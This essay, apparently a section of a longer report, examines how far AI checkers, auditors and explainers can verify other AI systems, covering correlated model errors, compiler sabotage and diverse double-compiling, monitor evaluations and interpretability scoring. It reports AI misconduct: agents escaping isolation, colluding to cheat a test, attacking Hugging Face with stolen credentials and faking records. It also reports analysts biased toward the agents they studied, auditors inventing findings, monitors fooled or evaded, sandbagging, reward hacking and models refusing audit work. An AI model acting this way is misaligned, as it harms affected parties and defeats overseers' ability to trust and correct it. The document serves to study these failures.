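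Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) write in *ZKTorch* that these proofs convince the user that a model's output "is correct". Here, "correct" means only that the provider computed the output as stated. In the first example, a proof of inference from the reviewer model could have shown the engineer that the reviewer processed the final code and returned "approved", but the proof would have been equally valid for a reviewer that approves everything.

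A proof of training shows that a model's weights came from a stated procedure and data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is one attempt to make this practical for language models. Such a proof could help rule out secret changes to the weights or data, but it doesn't show that the procedure produces a good model. It may not even rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one that an attacker can plant while following the prescribed training method on the prescribed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. To rule out this attack, the proof would also have to show that the trainer didn't control the source of those numbers.

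### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certifying AI systems using three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

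Suppose an AI designs a controller for a chemical plant. The world model describes how the valves affect pressure, the specification requires the pressure to stay below a limit, and the verifier checks a proof that it will.

The controller can be ordinary code instead of a neural network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests having powerful networks write the code, which people can verify and then use. This avoids many of the difficulties of certifying a network, but it works only for tasks that ordinary code can do well.

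As of 2026, the verifiers are well ahead of the other two parts. AI can produce very large machine-checked proofs, but the world models in use are small. One set of competition problems combined networks with the dynamics of simple control tasks and described each system's state with two to six numbers. The best tools settled all 12 questions, finding that the property held in six cases and failed in six.

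Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Nobody has complete rules or exact measurements for a human body, for example, so nobody can prove how it will respond to a new molecule. Dickson doubts that AI will soon provide such rules and measurements. He adds that a guarantee about a physical device needs continuing inspection, because someone might tamper with the device after the proof.

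Dalrymple and colleagues reply to part of this. Their proposal requires a model of the world with only enough detail for the specification, and they recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible. For example, the model of the plant could assume that a valve takes anywhere from one to five seconds to close. Engineers already use safety margins of this kind.

This reply is good for plants and power grids but much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people, because a model that allowed for every way they might react would rule out almost anything the AI could say. Dickson's point about tampering is also still valid, although it applies to every physical safety device.

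AI developers may also want AI to write the world models, since detailed ones take a lot of work. A verifier can't check whether such a model is accurate, because it only works out what follows from the model. In one competition benchmark, the model of how a small drone flies was itself a trained neural network. Two tools settled all 80 questions about the drone's stability, but their answers apply to a real drone only as far as the network describes it accurately.

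People can compare a world model's predictions with real measurements, such as those from test flights. This avoids relying on the AI that wrote the model, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to test. An AI searching for a plan that passes verification may also find one that passes only because of a mistake in the world model, much as the false Collatz disproof relied on mistakes in two kernels.

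Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use several world models, so a developer could ask a second AI to write another independently. But if both AIs left wind out of their models, the verifier could approve the controller under both, and the drone could still crash in a gale.

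## How much does a second AI checker add to the first?

How much a second checker adds depends on how often each checker misses a fault and how often both miss the same one. For example, if two AIs both leave wind out of their models of a drone, the second model adds no protection against failures in strong wind.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 100. If the two checkers' misses are unrelated, the second catches 90 of those 100, and 1% of all faults get past both. If the second checker is an exact copy of the first, it catches none of the 100.

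Most pairs fall somewhere between. Their correlation, r, is 0 when their misses are unrelated and 1 when they always miss the same faults. If each checker misses a fault with probability q, both miss it with probability

q² + r·q(1 − q).

The q² is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and q(1 − q) is the most that could be added to it. With q = 10% and r = 0.5, the result is 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%, so the second checker catches only 45 of the 100 faults that the first missed. (It also rejects some good work that the first had passed, a cost that the formula leaves out.)

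### A floor that more checkers can't lower

A common-cause failure occurs when one underlying flaw makes several checkers fail on the same case. Suppose every model of a certain kind misses the same 2% of faults, perhaps because they all learned the same falsehood. Each model misses 10% of faults in total, and its other misses are independent of the other models' misses.

| Number of checkers | Faults that all miss, if misses are unrelated | Faults that all miss, if 2% are invisible to every model |
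|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding more of these checkers never brings the rate below 2%, even though the correlation between any two is only about 0.18. A low correlation between pairs therefore doesn't rule out such a floor.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines how often 67 models fail on the same questions. No method of voting, or of choosing which model's answer to use, can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. For open-ended questions, estimates based on correlations between pairs of models understate the share that every model gets wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that review other agents' logs, and to safety assessments that count several related tests as separate evidence.

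### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the output most of them agree on. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

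Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in understanding. The programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' grasp of geometry, not the specification. Inexperience doesn't explain all of the shared faults, because the most experienced real-time programmer's program had several of them.

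Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One program failed 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed all of the same tests, so it would have been useless as a check. Yet more than three-quarters of the pairs with one program from each university never failed together. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming can still help, but less than it would if the programs failed independently, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

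*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting again with many versions of the same program, because language models have made each version cheap to produce. Whether the extra versions help depends partly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

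Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

More capable models also make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity with a score that is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their data.

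Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of this rise. Errors in the answer key may explain some of it, since two excellent models would both answer a mislabelled question correctly and be marked wrong. All of the models studied are now old, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, although Kim and colleagues saw the same trend when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions.

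Even if the trend continues, pairs of better models may let fewer faults through. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of faults get past both. If their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% get past both. But the second checker adds less in the newer pair, where it catches 38% of the faults the first misses, compared with 56% in the older pair.

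### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

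k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is still useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be from nine independent judges.

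Kohli's test may exaggerate how often the judges were wrong. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different test, where the judges compared pairs of answers.

Voting can even make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An outvoted minority may be the only sign of a mistake, so it is often better to investigate disagreements than to count votes. This only works if someone can find out which model was right, and with 15 models there may be many disagreements.

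When every model gets a question wrong, comparing their answers can't reveal the right one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On the same benchmark, the share missed by all 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* was close to zero, so this share can fall as models improve. But on a set of hard science questions, there were some that every model missed when models had to write their own answers, and almost none when they chose from a list. With 67 models choosing from a list, one may guess correctly by chance. A code reviewer has no list of possible bugs to choose from, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

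### Judges that favour their relatives

A model may also overrate its own work or a related model's. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores with separate judgements of the answers' quality.

*Play Favorites* (2025) also accounts for answer quality, and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges didn't, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

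Self-preference can also be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges assessed smaller models from their own families. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge favoured its relative by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its relative by 2.8. No single correction therefore works for every judge, and users have to measure self-preference in the one they plan to use.

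Using a checker from a different model family doesn't remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

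Shared errors can produce this result without any favouritism. If a judge would give the same false answer as the model it is marking, it will mark that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, particularly models from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because a judge that would get a question wrong will mark the right answer as incorrect.

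### A compiler that hides its own sabotage

A second tool can sometimes expose a fault in the first, even when nobody fully trusts either. The best example comes from compilers.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described how a compiler could carry sabotage that appears nowhere in its source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use the existing compiler to build the next one. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. He also made it insert both changes into any new version of itself that it compiled.

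Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the sabotaged one would be sabotaged too. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code.

For years there was no effective way to detect such an attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains a method that Wheeler developed from an idea by Henry Spencer. In its simplest form, the method uses a suspect compiler, the source code it supposedly came from, and an unrelated compiler.

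1. The tester compiles the source code with the suspect compiler and checks that the result is identical to the suspect. This confirms that the tester can repeat the build, but a sabotaged compiler passes too.
2. The tester compiles the same source code with the outside compiler. The result is a "bridge" compiler. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, because the outside compiler translates programs in its own way, but it should behave as the source code describes.
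3. The tester uses the bridge compiler to compile the source code again. If the suspect is honest, the bridge and the suspect are two translations of the same program, so they should produce identical output from the same input.
4. The tester compares this output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's sabotage, the sabotage isn't in the source code, so the outside compiler can't copy it into its output. The output of step 3 is then clean and doesn't match the suspect.

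The method assumes that neither the outside compiler nor anything else used in the test contains hidden code that affects these compilations. The outside compiler must also translate this source code correctly, and the compiler that the source describes must always produce the same output from the same input. If one of these conditions fails, even a compiler without hidden code may not match the test's result.

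The outside compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the test. An attacker would have to sabotage both compilers in matching ways, and Wheeler points out that the defender can choose the outside compiler after the attack.

Wheeler has demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately sabotaged one. Other developers applied it to a small compiler called GNU Mes and got identical results on three operating systems. Wheeler notes that all three tests used versions of GCC, so they add only limited confidence, although a later test used a different compiler. A match shows that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source code, but not that the source code is harmless.

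### What could play the outside compiler's part for AI?

The nearest equivalent for a trained model would be to repeat its training with independently built software and check that the weights match. This would be expensive, and small differences in how computers round numbers can make the weights differ even without tampering.

If an earlier model wrote or graded some of the training data, retraining on the same data would reproduce any flaw that model introduced, much as a sabotaged compiler passes step 1. An unrelated model could write the data again, but the new weights would then differ even if the original data had no flaw, so comparing the two sets of weights would no longer reveal whether anything was wrong.

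Exact comparison is more practical for some model outputs. If two models each translate an old program into a new language, a short script can run both translations on the same inputs and flag every difference in the results. The script will miss errors that both translations share, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests there will be some.

Reviews can't be compared in this way, because two good reviewers may write quite different reviews. But Wheeler's assumption is still a useful guide. The user needs good reason to think the second reviewer doesn't share the first one's fault in the case at hand, but the second doesn't have to be better than the first or trustworthy in general. One way to get evidence of this is to collect errors the first reviewer missed and see how many the second finds.

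### Shared mistakes and deliberate agreement

The measurements so far in this section cover only mistakes. Two models might also approve each other's bad work deliberately, because their training has given them aims that doing so would serve. An observer would see the same two approvals in either case.

The difference matters because the formula uses a correlation measured in tests. Tests with enough suitable faults should reveal a blind spot that two models share. But models that agree deliberately might do so only when the consequences are real, and a low correlation in tests would then be misleading. The measurements above don't show how likely this is. For important decisions, the possibility is a reason to include at least one check whose result no model can influence.

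### Which differences help most?

Asking the same model again helps least. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that if training has consistently taught a model an error, every answer will repeat it. Small changes to the instructions don't solve this. Kohli tried different prompts and asked the judges to reason step by step, but the panel was still worth about two votes.

Choosing a second checker from a different developer helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. It used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity to predict whether the model treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two probes in a pair still both accepted 8.9%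 of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a user would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by knowing who made the models.

Different training data should help when the fault is a false claim that models learned in training. But developers publish little about their data, and much of it probably overlaps. None of these experiments varied only the training data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

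Changing the method of checking can reveal errors that a second opinion would repeat. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error, which the tester can detect without knowing the right answer. On one dataset, typically 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The method could prove an error in at most 11% of the claims they both accepted on any dataset. It can't detect an error when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

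A tool that isn't a language model can be worth adding even if it is much less accurate. For example, if a testing program misses 40% of faults, a model misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. Two models that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5%. If every model misses the same 2% of faults, adding models can't bring the miss rate below 2%, but adding a program that catches 60% of those faults lowers that limit to 0.8%.

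Such tools can still fail together, as Lean's official kernel and nanoda did on the false Collatz disproof. They can also share a bad specification. If the engineer with the training filter sets two models and a testing program to look only for exact copies of test questions, all three can work correctly and still approve a filter that lets reworded questions through.

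## How reliable are AI agents at investigating other AI agents?

Most of the experiments on second checkers used questions with known answers. In the summer of 2026, three investigators used AI to investigate a question that nobody could yet answer: why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

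### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were very long. If they averaged a million words, each would take 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the three investigators, working twelve hours a day, could together have read about three.

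They therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysts searched the transcripts, sorted them by behaviour and picked out short passages for the investigators to read. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but had to rely on the analysts for much of the rest.

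GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model ran nearly all the others. The investigators were relying on a model to explain misconduct committed partly by copies of itself. They didn't rely on it entirely, because they read some of the evidence themselves, but the AI analysts might have shared whatever caused the attacking agents to misbehave.

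The investigation also depended on trusting OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts and the analysts and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

Wijk and colleagues expect that the analysts made errors nobody has caught. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

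The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change an innocent-looking label. The analyst that reported this did not clearly explain that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive, which the investigators considered "substantially misleading".

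A second analyst then reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious. It argued that the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the project's owner. This second review made the account less accurate, because the board's approval came from other agents, who weren't entitled to give it.

The investigators also had no reliable protection against analysts that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made the analysts more likely to do the same. The investigators never caught an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. The pull request doesn't show whether an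 analyst lied, because a biased analyst could have written the same account as a dishonest one.

AI investigators can also be too harsh. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes early attempts to train AI auditors to find bad behaviour in other models. The auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers got better results by rewarding the better of two investigations and by including models that had no planted fault to find. People who use AI investigators therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every one is too lenient.

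Wijk and colleagues defend their use of AI by saying that a similar investigation without it would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Both claims are plausible. Without AI, they could realistically have read about three transcripts in full and sampled the rest, which would hardly have been enough to explain how hundreds of agents had worked together.

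Even with AI's help, the investigators nearly missed much of the story. Greenblatt writes that they learned of some key events only on their third visit to OpenAI, partly because the transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. He adds that the AI analysts had trouble working out what had happened, although they were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the data at once.

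### Which findings could people confirm?

Readers can accept some findings with little trust in the analysts. The messages still exist, and the investigators read many of them. A simple text search found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board, which fits the figure of about 1,200 agents. Anyone with the data could repeat that search without using an AI model.

The investigators could also test the timeline. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the analysts helped build a program to estimate the times. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the program's estimates were within a few minutes of them. In a larger test, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times from the program one at a time. Its typical error was 12 seconds, although one estimate was about nine hours off.

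To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and asked an analyst to find where an agent had written each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 of them. These answers are much like certificates, because the analyst may have to search 1,300 transcripts to find the right place, but a checker can confirm it by looking at only one.

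Even the original records weren't completely reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. By the time OpenAI copied the board, agents also had enough access to the company's systems that they could feasibly have deleted messages. The investigators think it unlikely that deletions seriously affected their copy, but they couldn't rule it out.

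The figure of about 700 attackers and the explanation of their motives both depend much more on AI. GPT-5.6 Sol decided which transcripts showed an agent taking part. An analyst studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and reported that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. People read some of the agents' reasoning, and it supports the general picture, but they had no time to check the 97 classifications carefully.

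Claims that something didn't happen are even harder to confirm. The analysts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. A person can read those few examples, but can't confirm that there were no others without reading everything else. An early search for deception missed the faked entries, and a later search designed to find them still missed several. If an alert had reached someone at OpenAI, there would presumably be other evidence of it. But an agent that considered sending one and decided not to might have left no evidence outside its transcript.

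### How much misconduct do AI auditors catch?

To measure how much an auditor misses, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the answers. For this purpose, METR (2025) built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, which METR used to test AI monitors.

The tests covered reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for example by getting round its rules, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Each monitor rated every transcript from 0 to 10 for one kind of misconduct. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent transcripts would trigger it, since its staff could review about that many false alarms by hand. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

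Some of the cases they missed were obvious. In one, an agent had to make a program run faster but instead changed the clock that timed it. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. Someone who read only this explanation would have believed the monitor had checked for the kind of cheating it missed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests a year later and included newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. One reason for the lack of progress on sandbagging may be that some transcripts don't contain the evidence needed to detect it, however good the auditor is. METR had found that monitors did worse at detecting sandbagging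 when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one.

Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have avoided the refusals, but refusals could make it harder to find an auditor unrelated to the agents under investigation. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters that block work related to hacking.

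Both sets of results may be too optimistic about real sandbagging. To produce its examples, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from its reasoning. Many of the examples were obvious, and METR warns that an agent might hide its intentions better. The reward hacking was real, but METR had only 103 examples, so a catch rate of 87% could be off by six or seven percentage points through chance alone.

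The labels also depend partly on people, who can miss things. METR looked for reward hacking by searching for unusual scores and suspicious words, with some help from AI, and then manually reviewed the cases it found. A transcript containing a cheat that looked normal could therefore have been labeled innocent, and an auditor that caught the cheat would have been marked wrong.

People labelled 1,014 transcripts innocent, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 51 alarms, some of which may be correct. METR also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed innocent without a full review, or nearly 500, are mislabelled, although it didn't use them to test the monitors.

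### When misconduct is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% can produce far more false alarms than real ones when the behavior being checked for is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe overstatement of success in about as many.

The table shows what would happen if an auditor read 10,000 transcripts, caught 80% of the misconduct and raised false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts.

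| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |

If misconduct occurred at Zhang's rate of 2%, about three in four alarms would be false. The auditor would still save people a lot of work, because they could read 650 transcripts instead of 10,000. If misconduct occurred in only one transcript in a thousand, they would have to read 508 transcripts to find eight real cases, and the auditor would miss two more.

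A more sensitive auditor would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

That second use depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. With the rates in the table, we can estimate the share of transcripts with misconduct as

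(share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05).

If the auditor flags 6.5% of transcripts, the estimate is 2%. But the correct figure is about 0.7% if the auditor's true false-alarm rate on these transcripts is 6%, and about 3.3% if it is 4%. A false-alarm rate measured on MALT might easily be off by a percentage point on a company's own transcripts. People can correct for this by reading a random sample of the alarms and some of the transcripts the auditor passed.

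False alarms matter less for the count of agents that attacked Hugging Face, because more than half of the transcripts involved the attack. Nobody measured GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates on these transcripts, but suppose it caught 95% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents. If 705 of 1,300 agents were attackers, it would miss about 35 and wrongly add about 30, for a total of 700. For something that almost no agent did, the same 5% would produce about 65 false alarms, so someone would have to read each flagged transcript before relying on the count.

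### Finding errors and judging what matters

AI can be much better at finding well-defined errors than at open-ended investigation. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol, apparently the same model that the Hugging Face investigators used, found 99% in the part of the test where each paper had one error.

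The investigators gave their analysts a very different task. The analysts had to decide which of more than a million entries mattered, and the meaning of a message often depended on what an agent had read or done earlier. They also had to work out what the agents were trying to achieve, even though some were faking records. There was no answer key to check their account against.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries, both of which an investigator of other agents needs. The report covers models from early 2026, so newer models may be better.

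METR also tested how well monitoring software works against someone deliberately trying to evade it. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR found that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. It therefore thinks current models, which do their hardest reasoning in writing, would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

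Investigators could test their analysts' judgement by staging episodes, so that they know exactly what happened, and mixing them into the real transcripts. Testers do something similar when they plant flaws in code to check a reviewer. The staged episodes would need to be realistic, because an analyst that recognised a test might take more care with it than with the real transcripts.

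## How can an AI's explanation of another AI be tested?

When an AI analyst misdescribed an agent's malicious code change, the investigators at OpenAI could find the mistake by reading the transcript. Mistakes are harder to find when an AI explains what happens inside another model, because the explanation describes long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

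In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing.

In one thought experiment, a system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they would make better decisions with the highlights than without them. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the system chose its answer, and an engineer who relied on them to repair the system would change the wrong thing.

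Neither better decisions by users nor their approval is evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need one. They also warn against grading explanations by what the model should have done, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may describe a foolish procedure.

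Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful to a model, since it has to be simpler and so leaves something out. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs.

### One model describes, another predicts

Automated interpretability means using AI to explain the parts of another AI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the best-known version. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. A neuron produces a number, its activity, for each word or part of a word that the model reads. The method has four steps:

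1. Researchers run the older model on many texts and record one neuron's activity at each word.
2. GPT-4, as the explainer, sees some excerpts with the activity marked and writes a short description, such as "the years 2000 and 2001".
3. GPT-4, now as the predictor, gets the description and some excerpts without the activity, and predicts the activity at each word.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This is the description's score. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

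Suppose the neuron is active only on "2000". For the sentence "The bakery opened in 2000", the actual activity might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 and the prediction 0, 0, 0, 0, 8. The score is a perfect 1, although the description wrongly includes 2001. If the predictor also gets "The bakery closed in 2001", it will predict activity on "2001", where there is none, and the score over both sentences will fall to 0.67.

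*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of years to show why the scores were too high. GPT-4's scores came from only ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", all five random ones will lack it about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues therefore wrote tests aimed at each description. They took 300 neurons from the top 0.6% by score, all scoring at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the test phrases that its description covered, and the description covered only half of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores did no better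 on the new tests.

Another model, GPT-3.5, generated the test sentences and judged which phrases fitted each description. This could have made the test circular too, but Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

### The circle inside the score

Better sampling would fix the problem with "2001", but the score would still only test whether the predictor can use the explainer's description. The explainer and the predictor are both language models, and in this case the same one, so a person may interpret the description differently.

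Ordinary vagueness can lead a model and a person to read the same description differently. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues ask whether that includes question marks. A second copy of GPT-4 may well interpret the description the same way as the first, while a person misreads it. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. In an extreme case, two models could both use "birthday parties" to mean passwords, and the description would score highly. Experiments have shown that models can produce misleading labels that still score well.

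Researchers could have a person make the predictions instead. Nobody could do this for 300,000 neurons, but testing a random sample would show how much the AI's scores overstate what people can learn from the descriptions. A predictor from another model family would be quicker, though unrelated models can share patterns of language as well as mistakes.

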